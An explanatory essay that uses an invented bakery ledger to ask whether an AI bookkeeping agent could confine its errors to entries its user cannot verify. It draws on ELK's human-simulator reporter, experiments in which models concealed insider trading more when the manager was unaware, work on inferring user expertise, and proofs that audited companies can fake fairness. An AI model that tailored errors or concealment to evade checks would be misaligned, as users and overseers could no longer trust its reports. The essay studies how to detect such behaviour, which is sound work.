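# AI agents that fit their errors to what a user can check

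## What does it mean for an AI agent to fit its errors to what a user can check?

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that carries out multi-step tasks for a user. It reads files, fills in forms, sends messages and reports what it did. Users seldom see all of that work. They compare the part they know about with what they expected, and if it matches, they tend to trust the rest. That trust is misplaced if the agent's errors are mostly in the part they know nothing about.

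Suppose a bakery owner has handed her bookkeeping to such an agent. In March it records 200 entries, including flour deliveries, wages, card takings, an oven repair, and that month's share of the annual insurance premium. She can confirm 40 of them from memory, since she signed for the flour, knows what she pays her two assistants, and remembers the oven repair. The other 160 mean little to her. At the end of the month she reads the list, checks the 40 she recognizes, and finds nothing wrong.

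Two very different bookkeepers could have produced that list. One makes mistakes anywhere, including in the flour deliveries, so it will eventually get one of the 40 wrong, and sooner if it makes more mistakes. The other makes mistakes only among the 160, so her monthly check never finds any, however many there are.

The bakery is invented, but mistakes in its books are plausible. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett et al., 2026) tested nine leading models on month-end work from ten made-up companies, using tasks and marking criteria written by accountants. The best model met 56.4% of the criteria. No model got more than 2.6% of the tasks fully right in all eight of its attempts. Each task draws on seven or eight source files, so it is harder than entering a flour bill, and the share of criteria met is not an error rate per entry. Still, it seems fair to assume that the owner's books contain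 errors and to ask where they are.

Her way of checking is also common. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports that users typically compared the final screenshot with the result they expected. The most frequent agent error in that study was a mismatch between the action the agent listed and the action it took. In one travel-planning task, the agent listed a click on July 4th, but the screenshot showed July 9th. Anyone who knows which day they want to leave can catch that error, but the owner doesn't know what to expect in most of her ledger.

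### Terms

Private knowledge means facts a user can confirm from memory, experience or expertise, without the agent's help or an outside source. These facts need not be secret. The flour delivery is also on the supplier's invoice, which the agent may well have read. An audit is any comparison of an agent's claims or actions with independent evidence, so the owner's monthly read-through and an accountant's visit are both audits. Tailoring means placing errors or misconduct according to what a particular user can check, whether by intent or learned habit. The bookkeeper that errs only among the 160 may be tailoring, depending on why its errors fall there.

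Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear or already believe, at the cost of accuracy. It is common. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites tests of seven model families in which models agreed with a user's wrong belief 63.7% of the time on average when the user simply stated it as an opinion. Sycophancy puts errors where the user has a view, while tailoring puts them where the user has none. For example, if the owner of a business insists that twelve sacks of flour came when only ten did, a sycophantic bookkeeper writes twelve, whereas a tailored error would be in an entry the owner has no view about. A disposition to write whatever the owner will accept could produce both kinds of error.

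The mechanism behind sycophancy may not explain why an agent would fit its errors to what a user can check. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats deference to the user as one case of how models revise their answers when new information enters the conversation. When a claim from an apparently reliable source contradicted the user's stated belief in the same prompt, models more often sided with the source. On that account, a model might well favor the invoice over the owner's faulty memory. But the account applies only when the user has stated a belief, and the owner has said nothing about most of the 160.

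Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what the measure was meant to capture. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the example of a language model that has to write code to pass a set of tests, and hard-codes solutions to those tests instead of writing a correct general program. The program works on the tested inputs and fails on others. This is the same problem as in the bakery example, with the test suite in place of the owner.

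Researchers classify sycophancy differently. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists it as a form of reward hacking. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reserves "reward hacking" for what models learn to exploit during training, and puts sycophancy under "specification gaming", meaning unintended behaviour that exploits a flaw in the task once the model is in use. It adds that specification gaming may often come from training. The distinction matters to the owner because she sees only the model in use, and the cause of its errors may lie in a training process she has no access to.

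### Where the question comes from

The idea that a user's own knowledge might expose a far more capable system comes from an older discussion about superintelligence. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, calls an agent efficient, relative to you and within some domain, if it never makes a real error that you can systematically predict. An agent is epistemically efficient if you cannot predict which way its estimates will be off. It is instrumentally efficient if its strategy does at least as well, by its own preferences, as the best one you can think of.

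A superintelligence's estimate of the number of hydrogen atoms in a star need not be exact, but you should not expect to know beforehand that it will be 10% too high. The agent could use the same reasoning that led you to that conclusion, and would already have corrected the estimate. Similarly, the share price of a large company can be badly wrong, yet anyone who claims a reliable method for predicting 10% moves over a month is almost certainly mistaken. The same idea applies to actions. When a modern chess program makes a move that looks like a blunder to an amateur, the amateur should conclude that the move was good for reasons they cannot see.

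A reader's comment under the entry turns this into a short proof. Assume that the agent never keeps a bias it knows about, and that it predicts its own remaining errors better than any human does. Then it can foresee any error a human can foresee, and will have removed it. The logic holds, but the assumption about prediction is open to question because a human may know things the agent doesn't. Suppose the owner paid a man sixty dollars in cash to clear a drain, and nobody wrote it down. She can predict that the books will leave the payment out, but the agent can't infer it from files that don't contain it, however well it reasons.

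Markets have the same gap. Arbital's scepticism applies to people who claim to predict prices from public information. A finance director who has seen unpublished results may have an edge, though under the strong form of market efficiency even insiders have none.

This is why private knowledge is appealing as a test. A person who cannot follow a much more capable system's reasoning may still know facts that the system cannot work out. But an honest bookkeeper would also miss the payment in the drain example, so it tests what the agent has access to and doesn't show whether the agent is careful or truthful. To test that, she needs facts that she knows independently and that the agent could have got right, like the flour. That test works only if the agent cannot tell that she knows them.

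If the agent can predict what she will test, the test fails, because the agent can get the flour, the wages and the oven right and do as it likes with the rest. It needs only a rough idea of which entries she would recognise, and it is not hard to guess that people remember deliveries they signed for. If she can see that a false flour entry would get caught, then an agent that is instrumentally efficient relative to her can see it too, and will not put a false entry there. Private knowledge is an exception only to epistemic efficiency, so it gives her no advantage in guessing what the agent will do about that knowledge.

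Arbital describes instrumentally efficient agents as unknown outside very limited domains. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments that efficiency amounts to being "smarter in every way", while most of the systems people worry about are smarter than humans only in some ways. He also argued that the safety problem does not change in kind when a system becomes efficient. An AI bookkeeper of today's quality will sometimes get the flour wrong, which an agent that tailored its errors perfectly would never do. But an agent can be mediocre at accounting and still be good at guessing what a bakery owner remembers, and the objection about tailored errors requires only that it guess well.

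*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) contains a closer precedent for the objection. It describes an AI system that guards a diamond while its owner watches through a camera. Some of the system's plans end with the diamond gone and the camera still showing it. The natural remedy is to train a "reporter", an added part of the model that answers questions about what really happened, on cases so simple that people are sure of the right answer. Two kinds of reporter would pass this training. The "direct translator" answers from the system's own understanding of events. The "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer. Their answers are identical wherever people can tell what happened, so the training can't select for the honest one. If the people who label the cases make a mistake, the simulator scores higher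 because it copies the mistake.

Christiano and colleagues offer this as a counterexample to a training method and don't predict which reporter training would find. In a guest post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, Cotra describes optimists who think that rewarding honest answers where humans can check is reasonably likely to produce a model that is also honest where they can't, and pessimists who think that kind of honesty is an especially unnatural result for training to produce. The owner faces a small version of the same question when she asks whether accuracy on the 40 carries over to the 160.

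### Three causes that look alike from the bakery

Suppose an accountant goes through all 200 entries and finds many errors, all among the 160. One explanation is that the agent deliberately skipped the tedious matching of receipts, or hid a payment, where it expected the owner not to notice. Another is that training left it with a habit. If the people or programs that graded the model could verify only some kinds of entry, the model may have learned to be careful only with those kinds, without any plan concerning this owner or anyone else. Experiments are needed to find out whether training does leave such habits.

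Alternatively, the agent may have been doing its best, and the entries it finds hard happen to be the ones the owner does not remember. That would be ignorance rather than tailoring, and it is plausible. In the tests that Benchek and colleagues ran, every model did worst on schedules and accruals, which involve assigning costs to the months they belong to (one model did equally badly in another category). A bakery owner remembers the oven but not how much of the insurance belongs to March. Across much of a ledger, the entries that are hard for the agent are probably also the ones the owner knows least about. Reasoning failures made up between 59% and 79% of the failures that the accounting researchers annotated in the three best models.

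Cotra uses an analogy to show how little behaviour reveals about motive. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The applicants include Saints, who want to help; Sycophants, who will do whatever pleases the child in the short term; and Schemers, who have plans of their own. All of them can pass any interview the child can devise. The bakery owner is better off than the child because she knows 40 of the answers, but on the other 160 she is in much the same position.

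Each cause takes different evidence to identify. Testing for ignorance means comparing tasks of equal difficulty. Flour deliveries are all about equally easy to record, but the owner can vouch only for those in weeks when she was in the shop. If errors are just as common in those weeks as in the weeks she was on holiday, what she can check is not causing them. Asking the agent the same question again in a new context also helps. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) counts a statement as a known falsehood only if the model believes the opposite, and warns that one must track whether that belief persists when the context changes. An agent that gives the same wrong insurance figure however anyone asks probably doesn't know a better one. Even an inconsistent answer proves little, and the marking rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) exclude contradictions that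 a typo, a mix-up of options or unresolved reasoning could explain.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up to the diamond problem, offers another comparison, between two situations that look identical to the human but differ in fact. A human simulator must give the same answer in both. In the bakery, we could make this comparison by changing the receipt behind one of the 160 entries. A bookkeeper that works from receipts would change the entry, while one that writes whatever looks plausible to the owner would leave it alone.

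If the errors do cluster in her holiday weeks, the agent's care depends on what she can check, and ignorance no longer explains the pattern. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, ran a roughly similar experiment on two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In the story given to the models, a trading agent buys shares on an inside tip and must then say whether it had received non-public information. In one version the manager already knew about the tip, and in the other she did not. Gemma's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher when the manager did not know, and Qwen's was 13 points higher.

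So these models do respond to what the other party knows, which tailoring requires, but the size of the response depends on how the question is framed. The differences were 59 and 25 points with positively framed questions, and 8 and 1 with negatively framed ones. I would not rely much on an effect that nearly vanishes in one of two models under negative framing, especially since the result comes from a single preprint about a fictional trading desk.

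Such a result also does not establish that the model had a plan. Shkolnikov imagines a device that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, the device trades and then denies it, without any motive. A false statement therefore does not show that the model preferred the falsehood, and a preference for the falsehood does not show that the model preferred it because it misleads. Even a preference that does depend on misleading someone may have come from the prompt or from training. In a later experiment, a prompt that spelled out the deceptive tactic raised concealment more than a prompt that supplied only a goal and a reason to conceal. The difference was 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen.

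*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) sets out a definition of intent from Ward and colleagues that can be used to test for a deliberate strategy without access to the agent's mind. An agent brings about an outcome intentionally if it chose one action over another because of that outcome, so that if the outcome were guaranteed, some alternative would be just as good. If the owner were guaranteed to approve the books whatever was in them, an agent that took care over the 40 to win her approval would no longer have that reason, and we would expect it to stop taking care, whereas an agent acting out of habit would carry on. But it is hard to get an agent to believe the guarantee. Shkolnikov tried to vary what models stood to gain or lose by concealment, but could draw no firm conclusion because checks on whether the models had registered the stakes did not meet the required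 standard.

The best evidence for a habit is in the training history: what the graders could see, what they rewarded, and whether the agent's errors fall where the graders could not check or where this owner cannot. A fixed habit would produce errors in the same places for a bakery owner and a professional accountant. But a habit could also respond to signs of expertise in a user's writing, so errors that move from one user to the next do not prove that the agent has a plan. Only the developer has the training records, and the other comparisons need someone who knows the truth about entries the owner cannot verify.

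## How much can an agent learn about what a user knows?

The bookkeeping agent needs some idea of which entries the bakery owner cannot vouch for if it is to keep its errors among them. It doesn't need to know everything she knows. Being ignorant of a fact doesn't make it harder for the agent to tailor its errors, but being unsure whether she knows that fact does.

Suppose the owner tests the agent by asking what the bakery spent on clearing the drain in March, a cash payment that nobody wrote down. Her question suggests that she has a payment in mind, so the agent can truthfully reply that it finds no record and ask her for the amount. Even an agent that is careless with the other entries loses nothing by admitting this gap, because it is the one place where she would catch an invented amount. If she hadn't asked, the agent could have left out the drain and made its claims about other entries.

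Now suppose the supplier's invoice shows twelve sacks of flour arriving on a day when, according to the staff rota, the owner was at home. In fact she had dropped in to fetch her coat and counted the sacks. The agent knows exactly what arrived, but it has no way of knowing that she does too. If it gets that entry wrong, she will notice.

The agent needs only a fairly rough guess about what she remembers. If it makes ten errors at random among the 200 entries in the March books, the chance that all ten miss the 40 she remembers is about 10%. If the errors fall only on entries the agent expects her not to remember, and she does remember one in fifty of those, the chance is about 82%. The agent needs only ten entries it is confident about, such as the monthly share of an insurance premium.

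### What an insider's trade gives away

Economists similarly ask how much of what people know is already reflected in share prices. Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" the available information, and distinguished three forms of efficiency by what counts as available. In the weak form, the information is only past prices, so nobody can beat the market by studying them. The semi-strong form adds other obviously public information, such as earnings announcements and stock splits. The strong form adds private information, so even someone who alone knows a piece of news cannot expect higher trading profits from it.

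Fama thought the evidence supported the weak and semi-strong forms, but concluded that the strong form was "not strictly valid". Specialists, the dealers who handled orders on the New York Stock Exchange, could see unfilled orders that other traders couldn't, and apparently profited from them. Company officers sometimes knew things about their firms that were not yet public. Prices did not reflect this information because other traders had nothing to infer it from. General skill did not make up for lacking it. Michael Jensen's study of 115 mutual funds over ten years, which Fama reviews, found no sign that their professional managers had special information.

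Boldt and Arbit (1984), in *Efficient Markets and the Professional Investor*, also held that insiders can profit consistently, but they thought existing evidence could neither confirm nor refute the less stringent forms of the efficient market hypothesis. They cite one researcher's estimate that detecting long-term pricing errors averaging 30% would take 1,200 years of data.

In the bakery, the weak form would correspond to an agent that has learned all it can from its own past bookkeeping, and the semi-strong form to one that has also used every file it can open. Under the strong form, the books would already include the sixty dollars for the drain, but they don't, because the owner has inside knowledge of her own shop. A clever stranger with no private facts would be in the same position as Jensen's fund managers.

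But insiders who use what they know also give some of it away. Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama Efficient Markets and the Nobel Prize* explains that traders who see a sign that a share will be worth more buy it, which bids up the price until it reflects what they saw. Selling lowers the price in the same way. Fama reports a study by Myron Scholes of large sales of existing shares, after which the price fell by one to two per cent on average. The size of the sale made no difference to the fall, so Scholes concluded that other investors were reacting to somebody wanting to sell a large block, rather than to the extra supply of shares.

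Prices fell by far the most when the seller was the company itself or one of its officers. Traders generally didn't know who was selling at the time, and insiders had six days to report a sale. By then the price had on average finished adjusting.

The owner reveals what she knows in much the same way. If she writes that a delivery was ten sacks and not twelve, the agent learns the number and also learns that she counts sacks. If she asks why the oven repair is under equipment, it learns that she remembers the repair and has some idea of how accounts work. If she uses a word like "accrual", she has probably done bookkeeping before. The agent can also learn from her silence, though less. If she hasn't queried the insurance in six months, an agent with a record of those months could reasonably guess that she won't start now.

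How much this harms her depends on timing. A correction to the March books comes after the agent has committed to its March entries, so it still catches whatever is wrong in them and can help the agent only with April. A question she asks while the agent is still working on March may help it with the March entries too.

The market analogy is limited because an insider has to trade to profit, and the trade reveals that he knows something, whereas the owner can check her 40 entries and say nothing. She can also ask about unfamiliar things to mislead the agent about what she knows. That takes her a minute, while a trader who buys shares to mislead the market has to put up money.

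The information leaked is also different. The sale of a large block tells the market something about the share. When the owner asks "Is the drain in there?", she reveals that she knows about a payment without revealing what it was. That is of limited use to a bookkeeper trying to get the figure right, but it is what a tailoring agent needs.

Competition also ensures that some traders will use a signal, because those who ignore it lose out to those who use it. A lone bookkeeping agent faces no comparable pressure to use what the owner accidentally reveals. It may miss the hint, or it may start each month with no memory of the last. Researchers can measure whether language models pick up such hints.

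### What language models can infer about a user

The older experiments concern personal traits. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) collected the public comments of 520 Reddit users and had nine language models guess eight attributes of each writer, including age, location, education and occupation. In an example invented for the paper, a commenter complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and that phrase is enough for GPT-4 to infer that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre.

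GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time overall, 71.6% for occupation and 67.8% for education. A guess counted as right if it matched the label researchers had given the profile by hand, and they kept only the labels they were fairly certain of. After a commercial tool removed place names and other obvious clues, GPT-4 still guessed the location correctly about 55% of the time, down from 86%.

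Staab and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that steers a friendly conversation towards clues about where the user lives, their age and their sex. GPT-4 played both sides, and the simulated users had instructions not to reveal any of this. The chatbot's guesses were right 59.2% of the time.

In those experiments, the model was asked for its guess. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) instead examined the estimates a chatbot forms internally while it answers ordinary questions. A panel beside the conversation showed the chatbot's current estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, with a confidence percentage for each. Users could overrule an estimate and get a new answer to match. So a model can estimate a user's education without being asked to, and its answers can depend on that estimate.

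None of this was surprising by 2026. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) reports that even relatively simple models can infer sensitive traits from the wording of Reddit comments. But whether someone has a degree is weak evidence of whether they remember a flour delivery. Recent work on expertise is closer to the owner's case because it concerns how much a person knows about the subject at hand.

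A single message is a poor guide to what a user knows, since anyone can paste a question full of jargon from a website. Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, had models sort users into five levels, from novice to expert, based on a question each user had typed. The models were right between 16% and 22% of the time, about as often as random guessing would be. DeepSeek V4-Pro did hardly better than the much older GPT-4o, which suggests that the problem lies in the message rather than the model.

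Accuracy rose sharply once the model could ask the user questions. After an average of 1.2 questions, it was between 77% and 87% with simulated users and between 56% and 77% with human participants. A bookkeeping agent has plenty of innocent reasons to ask questions. It can reasonably ask a client, "Would you like the insurance spread over the year?" and learn from her reply whether she understands what that means.

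Cao and Huang's participants, however, were each playing an assigned level, with a list of concepts that a person at that level should know. In *ExPerT*, Park, Tark and Gong (2026) studied people asking questions as themselves. Forty participants, mostly university students, used a chatbot for tasks in chemistry, computer science and business, and rated their own expertise for each of 1,270 queries. A model then predicted those ratings from the query's wording and the typing rhythm, with an average error of 0.398 on a five-point scale, or 0.488 without the typing data.

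That is a good result, though less dramatic than the 65.7% improvement Park and colleagues report over the best rival method. About half the queries (651) were rated "novice", so a program that always answered "novice" without reading the query would be off by about 0.95. The best rival did worse than that, with an error of 1.162.

The model also had ten other queries from the same person, each with that person's rating of their own expertise. Predictions were worse when the examples came from other people. In one case, the model judged a fluent typist asking about spectroscopy to be a beginner, partly because the same person's earlier queries had asked for careful explanations. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to an assistant with persistent memory. An agent that had kept the books for a year would have far more past messages to draw on, but few users rate their own expertise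 every time they write. The experiment also covered three assigned tasks, so we can't tell from it how much an agent would learn over months of ordinary use.

Models are much less accurate at inferring what people actually know. *RecQuest* (Kostric, Gadiraju and Balog, 2025) tested participants on 30 factual statements about a product, such as bicycles or laptops, then had them shop for one with a chatbot's help. The lowest-scoring fifth counted as novices, the highest-scoring fifth as experts, and the rest as intermediate. Models that read the 515 conversations put users in the correct group between 21% and 52% of the time. Always answering "intermediate" should be right about 60% of the time, and the best-scoring model leaned heavily towards that answer.

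Bicycle experts talked about brakes, motors and gravel, while novices used words like "recommend" and "new". Experts mentioned about nine specific product features per conversation and novices about seven. But differences of that size between group averages are weak evidence of how much any one person knows.

Kostric and colleagues also found that people's ratings of their own knowledge correlated only weakly with their test scores. Park and colleagues' model predicted self-ratings, so it may have learned to identify people who feel like experts, whether or not they are. That would still help an agent that tailors its errors, since confident users are presumably the ones who object. But the agent would misjudge an owner who remembers every bill she has paid, though she thinks she is bad with numbers.

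All of these experiments used broad levels of expertise, and none had a model guess which particular facts a user could confirm. For the bakery, the broad level may be the wrong thing to look at. The owner signed the delivery note, the rota lists the days she worked, and her mailbox contains her replies to invoices. An agent with access to those files can guess that she knows about the flour without estimating her expertise. I suspect this is the easier route for most agents that handle someone's paperwork, but these experiments don't test it.

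### What stays hard to guess

Relying on the rota also leads the agent to make a mistake about the day she came in for her coat. Unrecorded events like that are her best protection, but only if they concern an entry the agent has made a claim about, which the drain payment did not. She can't produce these events on demand, and there may be only a few in a month.

An agent also has difficulty detecting skill that people can't easily put into words. A baker who has worked with flour for twenty years may look at the monthly total and feel that it is too high for the bread she sold, even though she couldn't have said beforehand what the right figure was. Nothing in her messages would show that she has this sense. Cao and Huang's method tries to cover this intuitive know-how, but it reduces whatever it finds to one of the five levels.

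Experts who write plainly are also easy to underrate. One of Park and colleagues' participants, a self-rated expert, asked the chatbot to explain everything it knew about two methods of scheduling computer tasks. The model, working from the text alone, classified this person as a novice because the request was so broad. Adding the typing data corrected the mistake, but an agent that receives its instructions by email has none.

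The agent also has to account for what the owner will look up later. She may ignore the insurance entry in April, then go through every line in September because a bank wants to see her accounts before lending her money. This later check is not strictly a matter of private knowledge, and even the owner could not have predicted it in April, but it is still a risk to an agent that tailors its errors. The agent can still rely on what people usually do, and they probably never look at most small entries again.

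An agent is also unlikely to learn much about the people a user might ask for help. Her messages may show that she has never heard of an accrual, but they are unlikely to mention that her sister-in-law is an accountant who is coming to stay at Easter.

These uncertainties only partly protect the owner, because the agent can choose where to be careless. If it can't tell whether she saw a particular delivery, it can record that delivery correctly and save its errors for entries that hardly anyone would remember or look up. When the agent is unsure what she knows, it therefore has to be careful with more of the ledger, but it can still be careless with the rest.

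### Being able to guess and using the guess

None of this shows that agents exploit what they infer. Cao and Huang, and Park and colleagues, wanted to give people answers they could follow, and people liked the results. Participants in the *ExPerT* study rated answers written for their self-rated level 4.36 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.71 for ordinary answers. A human accountant also works out what a client understands, usually to explain things better. An agent that is instrumentally efficient in Arbital's sense would use what it had inferred about the owner wherever that served its aims. If its aim were to keep her books correctly, it would use those inferences to decide what to explain and which gaps to ask her about.

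Cao and Huang rated the factual accuracy of the answers. On one set of exam questions, GPT-4o scored 3.85 when it had first probed the simulated user's expertise and 3.84 when it had not. DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 4.08 with probing and 4.26 without it, but on the other set of questions its two scores were equal. These results don't clearly show that knowing more about users makes a model less accurate. But the scores are averages over all users, so they could hide worse answers for novices alongside better ones for experts.

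Shkolnikov's two models concealed more when the manager was unaware of the tip, but what she knew was written into the story. With a real user, an agent would have to work that out and then act on it, and a good experiment would test both steps together. Researchers could give an agent the same ledger and receipts on behalf of two clients, only one of whom shows in her messages that she understands payroll, while the other's messages show that she doesn't. If the agent makes more payroll errors for the client who seems not to understand payroll, its care depends on its estimate of what the client knows, whether it plans this or learned in training to single out some users. The researchers would have to count false entries separately from missing detail, because an agent that leaves out a technical note for a beginner may only be trying to be clear.

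## What does it prove when an agent passes the user's own checks?

The bakery owner has one agent, the March books and her memory, so she can only check whether the 40 entries she remembers are right. She can't give two clients the same ledger and compare how an agent treats them. If the 40 entries are right, how much she can conclude depends on how likely a bad bookkeeper was to get at least one of them wrong.

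### The chance of catching an error

Let q_i be the probability that she knows the right answer for entry i and notices if the agent got it wrong. For an oven repair she arranged herself, q might be 0.95. For the March share of the insurance premium, it might be 0.01. An error on entry i escapes her with probability 1 − q_i. If the agent makes errors on a set of entries E, and catching one error makes her no more or less likely to catch another, the chance that all of them escape is the product

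∏ (1 − q_i), over every entry i in E.

Suppose the agent makes eight errors in March. If they fall at random, each has a one in five chance of landing on an entry she remembers, so the chance that she catches none of them is about 0.8 to the eighth power, or 17%. The exact chance is slightly lower because the errors are in eight different entries, and each one that misses the 40 she remembers leaves fewer unremembered entries for the next. She catches at least one error about 84% of the time.

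An agent that can identify exactly which 40 she remembers puts all eight errors among the other 160. Every q_i in the product is then zero, so she catches none of them.

A real agent would have to guess which entries she won't remember. Suppose it picks 150 and is wrong about three. Each error it makes among those 150 then has a 2% chance of being one she can catch, so if it makes eight, she catches at least one about 15% of the time. A careless bookkeeper has a roughly even chance of being caught after three random errors, while this agent could make about thirty errors at the same risk.

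The formula assumes that her checks are independent, but they often aren't. If she drops in to fetch her coat on a day off, she may see everything that arrived that afternoon. If all eight errors concern that day, her chance of catching any of them is close to the chance that she drops in, which may be well below 15%.

### What she can learn from forty correct entries

Suppose that before opening the March books, she gives an 80% chance to an honest bookkeeper who makes no errors, 10% to a careless one who makes eight errors at random, and 10% to a tailoring one who knows exactly which entries she remembers. These starting figures are invented. She then finds all 40 entries correct.

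To update using Bayes' rule, she multiplies each starting probability by the chance that such a bookkeeper would get all 40 right, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

| Bookkeeper | Before the check | Chance of getting all 40 right | After the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 80% | 100% | 87% |
| Careless | 10% | 16% | 2% |
| Tailoring | 10% | 100% | 11% |

Passing the check makes carelessness much less likely but tailoring slightly more likely. Most careless bookkeepers would have failed, so probability shifts from carelessness to honesty and tailoring, in proportion to what each already had. The odds of honesty against tailoring stay at 8 to 1. Evidence changes the odds between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other, and an honest bookkeeper and a tailoring one were both certain to get the 40 right.

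Another clean month would nearly rule out carelessness but would not change the 8 to 1 odds. A better memory would have the same effect. If she remembered 150 entries and the agent knew exactly which, she would learn nothing more about whether it was honest. She would still be better off, because the agent could get only the other 50 entries wrong without her noticing.

It is generous to assume that an honest bookkeeper makes no errors, since the leading models did poorly on the accounting tasks that Benchek and colleagues set. Suppose an honest one makes two random slips a month. It would get all 40 entries right only 64% of the time, and the odds that the agent is honest rather than tailoring its errors would fall from 8 to 1 to about 5 to 1. Getting every entry she remembers right would then count slightly against the agent. The odds would probably fall by less than this, since a tailoring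 agent of ordinary ability would also slip on some of the 40.

If the agent has to guess what the user knows, passing her checks is some evidence that it is honest. A tailoring agent that makes eight errors a month, each with a 2% chance of being noticed, gets through the month unnoticed about 85% of the time, while an error-free agent always does. One clean month therefore raises the odds of honesty from 8:1 to a little over 9:1, and doubling them would take four or five such months.

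### Audits where the other side knows what to expect

Regulators have a similar problem when they test the automated systems that companies use to approve loans or take down posts. In a fairness audit, the regulator sends a system a batch of cases and compares how often two groups, such as men and women, get a favourable answer. On one common measure, demographic parity, the system is fair if the two rates are equal. Auditors currently have to notify the company in advance, so the company can use one model to answer the regulator and another to answer its customers.

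*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) asks whether an auditor can prevent this by already knowing some of the right answers. It defines an auditor prior as the set of models an auditor can reasonably expect, given what she knows about the task. For instance, she may know of a post that any unbiased moderation system would let through. She tests whether the company's answers are fair and whether they could have come from a model in her prior. If they are fair but could not have come from such a model, she concludes that the company has manipulated them.

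The model rests on two assumptions. The first is that the company's real system lies within the prior, so an honest company never looks dishonest. The second is that at least one fair model lies within the prior, since otherwise the auditor could fail the company without asking it anything.

According to their Theorem 3.2, a company that knows the auditor's prior can always appear both fair and honest. The company knows which models count as fair and, by assumption, which ones the auditor would find plausible. Some models are both, so it answers her questions using one of those. This works however many questions she asks and however she formed her prior.

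In the bakery example, the auditor's prior covers every possible ledger that agrees with the owner on her 40 entries. Some of those ledgers are wrong in dozens of other places, and an agent that knows the 40 entries can give her any of those ledgers.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues therefore consider an auditor who keeps her prior private. She collects cases for which she knows the right answers and doesn't show them to the company. She measures how far the company's answers are from hers, and treats the company's answers as manipulated if the distance reaches a threshold, τ. Because the company can't see her cases, its best plan is to start from its real answers, which it can assume are plausible, and change as few of them as it needs to look fair.

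Whether the auditor notices depends on τ and on δ, the distance between the correct answers and the nearest perfectly fair set of answers. If the correct answers are already fair, δ is zero, and the company can look fair without moving suspiciously far from the truth. She then has no chance of detecting it. If δ equals τ, every fair set of answers is too far from the truth, and she always detects it. Theorem 4.3 covers the cases in between, on the assumption that every model in the prior is equally likely. With n questions and r = δ/τ, her chance of detection is

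1 − [A + r(1 − r²)^((n−1)/2)] / W,

where A is the integral of sinⁿθ from 0 to arccos r, and W is the same integral from 0 to π/2. (The theorem as printed has a minus sign after A, which can give a probability above 1. The volumes in its proof add up to the version here.) For an audit of 100 questions, this comes to about 20% when r is 0.1, about 75% when r is 0.2, and about 98% when r is 0.3. An auditor who can afford a strict threshold therefore gains a lot from keeping her answers private.

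The experiments were less encouraging. The researchers trained models to predict whether people in Minnesota had jobs, using census data, and to recognise attributes such as smiling in photographs of celebrities. To simulate the dishonest company, they applied four existing methods for making a model fairer, but only to the answers the auditor would see. This could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups, and nearly all the methods could hide the original model's unfairness completely.

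They then set the threshold at the error rate of the most accurate model they had trained for each task, and varied the audit from 100 to 5,000 questions. In the smiling task, the unfairness that a company could hide shrank towards zero as the number of questions grew. In the other three settings, a company could still hide some unfairness even in large audits.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues attribute the difference to how uncertain the right answer is. It is usually clear whether someone is smiling, so honest models do about equally well, and an auditor can treat a small departure from the truth as suspicious. When honest models make more mistakes, manipulation can pass for ordinary error. By the same reasoning, the owner's best checks concern plain facts, such as the number of sacks in a delivery. Her feeling that the month's flour bill is too high for the bread she sold is a weaker check,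 because she might feel the same about an honest bookkeeper's total.

Much of the analysis doesn't fit her case. The company in the model knows that every question in the batch is a test and has to guess which answers the auditor expects, whereas the bookkeeping agent usually has the documents to work out the right answers and has to guess which of its 200 entries the owner can judge. Fairness is also a property of many answers. A company that wants to look fair has to change enough of them to shift an average, and those changes add up to a distance the auditor can measure, but a bookkeeper can do harm with one false entry. An auditor can also collect more cases, while the owner can't go back and witness more of what happened in March. The detection percentages therefore can't be used to estimate her odds of catching the agent. Theorem 3.2 does apply to her, because its proof needs only an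 overlap between what the agent is trying to submit and what she would accept.

An earlier paper by several of the same researchers, *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024), studies a different trick, in which a company shows the auditor a fair model and replaces it after the audit. The new model must give the same answers to the questions she asked, since she might ask them again, but can otherwise differ. If the company's type of model is flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers, the answers she has seen don't limit what the others can be, and no method of choosing questions can do better than random sampling. Experiments with popular models for tabular data supported this, as the more flexible ones were harder to audit reliably.

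Their proof concerns yes-or-no decisions and differences between groups, but the point about flexibility applies more widely. A language model can easily produce a ledger with 40 correct entries and any combination of errors in the other 160. If the owner thinks correct flour entries make correct insurance entries more likely, she is relying on a belief about how the agent works, which she can't confirm from the 40 entries.

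### Why training has the same blind spot

The people who train a model are in the owner's position too, because they can only grade answers they can judge. This is why training can't separate the direct translator from the human simulator in Christiano and colleagues' diamond problem. To explain how the two reporters work, the researchers imagine that people and machines reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The machine's network might contain a variable for what is at each point in the room. A person's would have coarser ones, such as whether the diamond is inside the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country.

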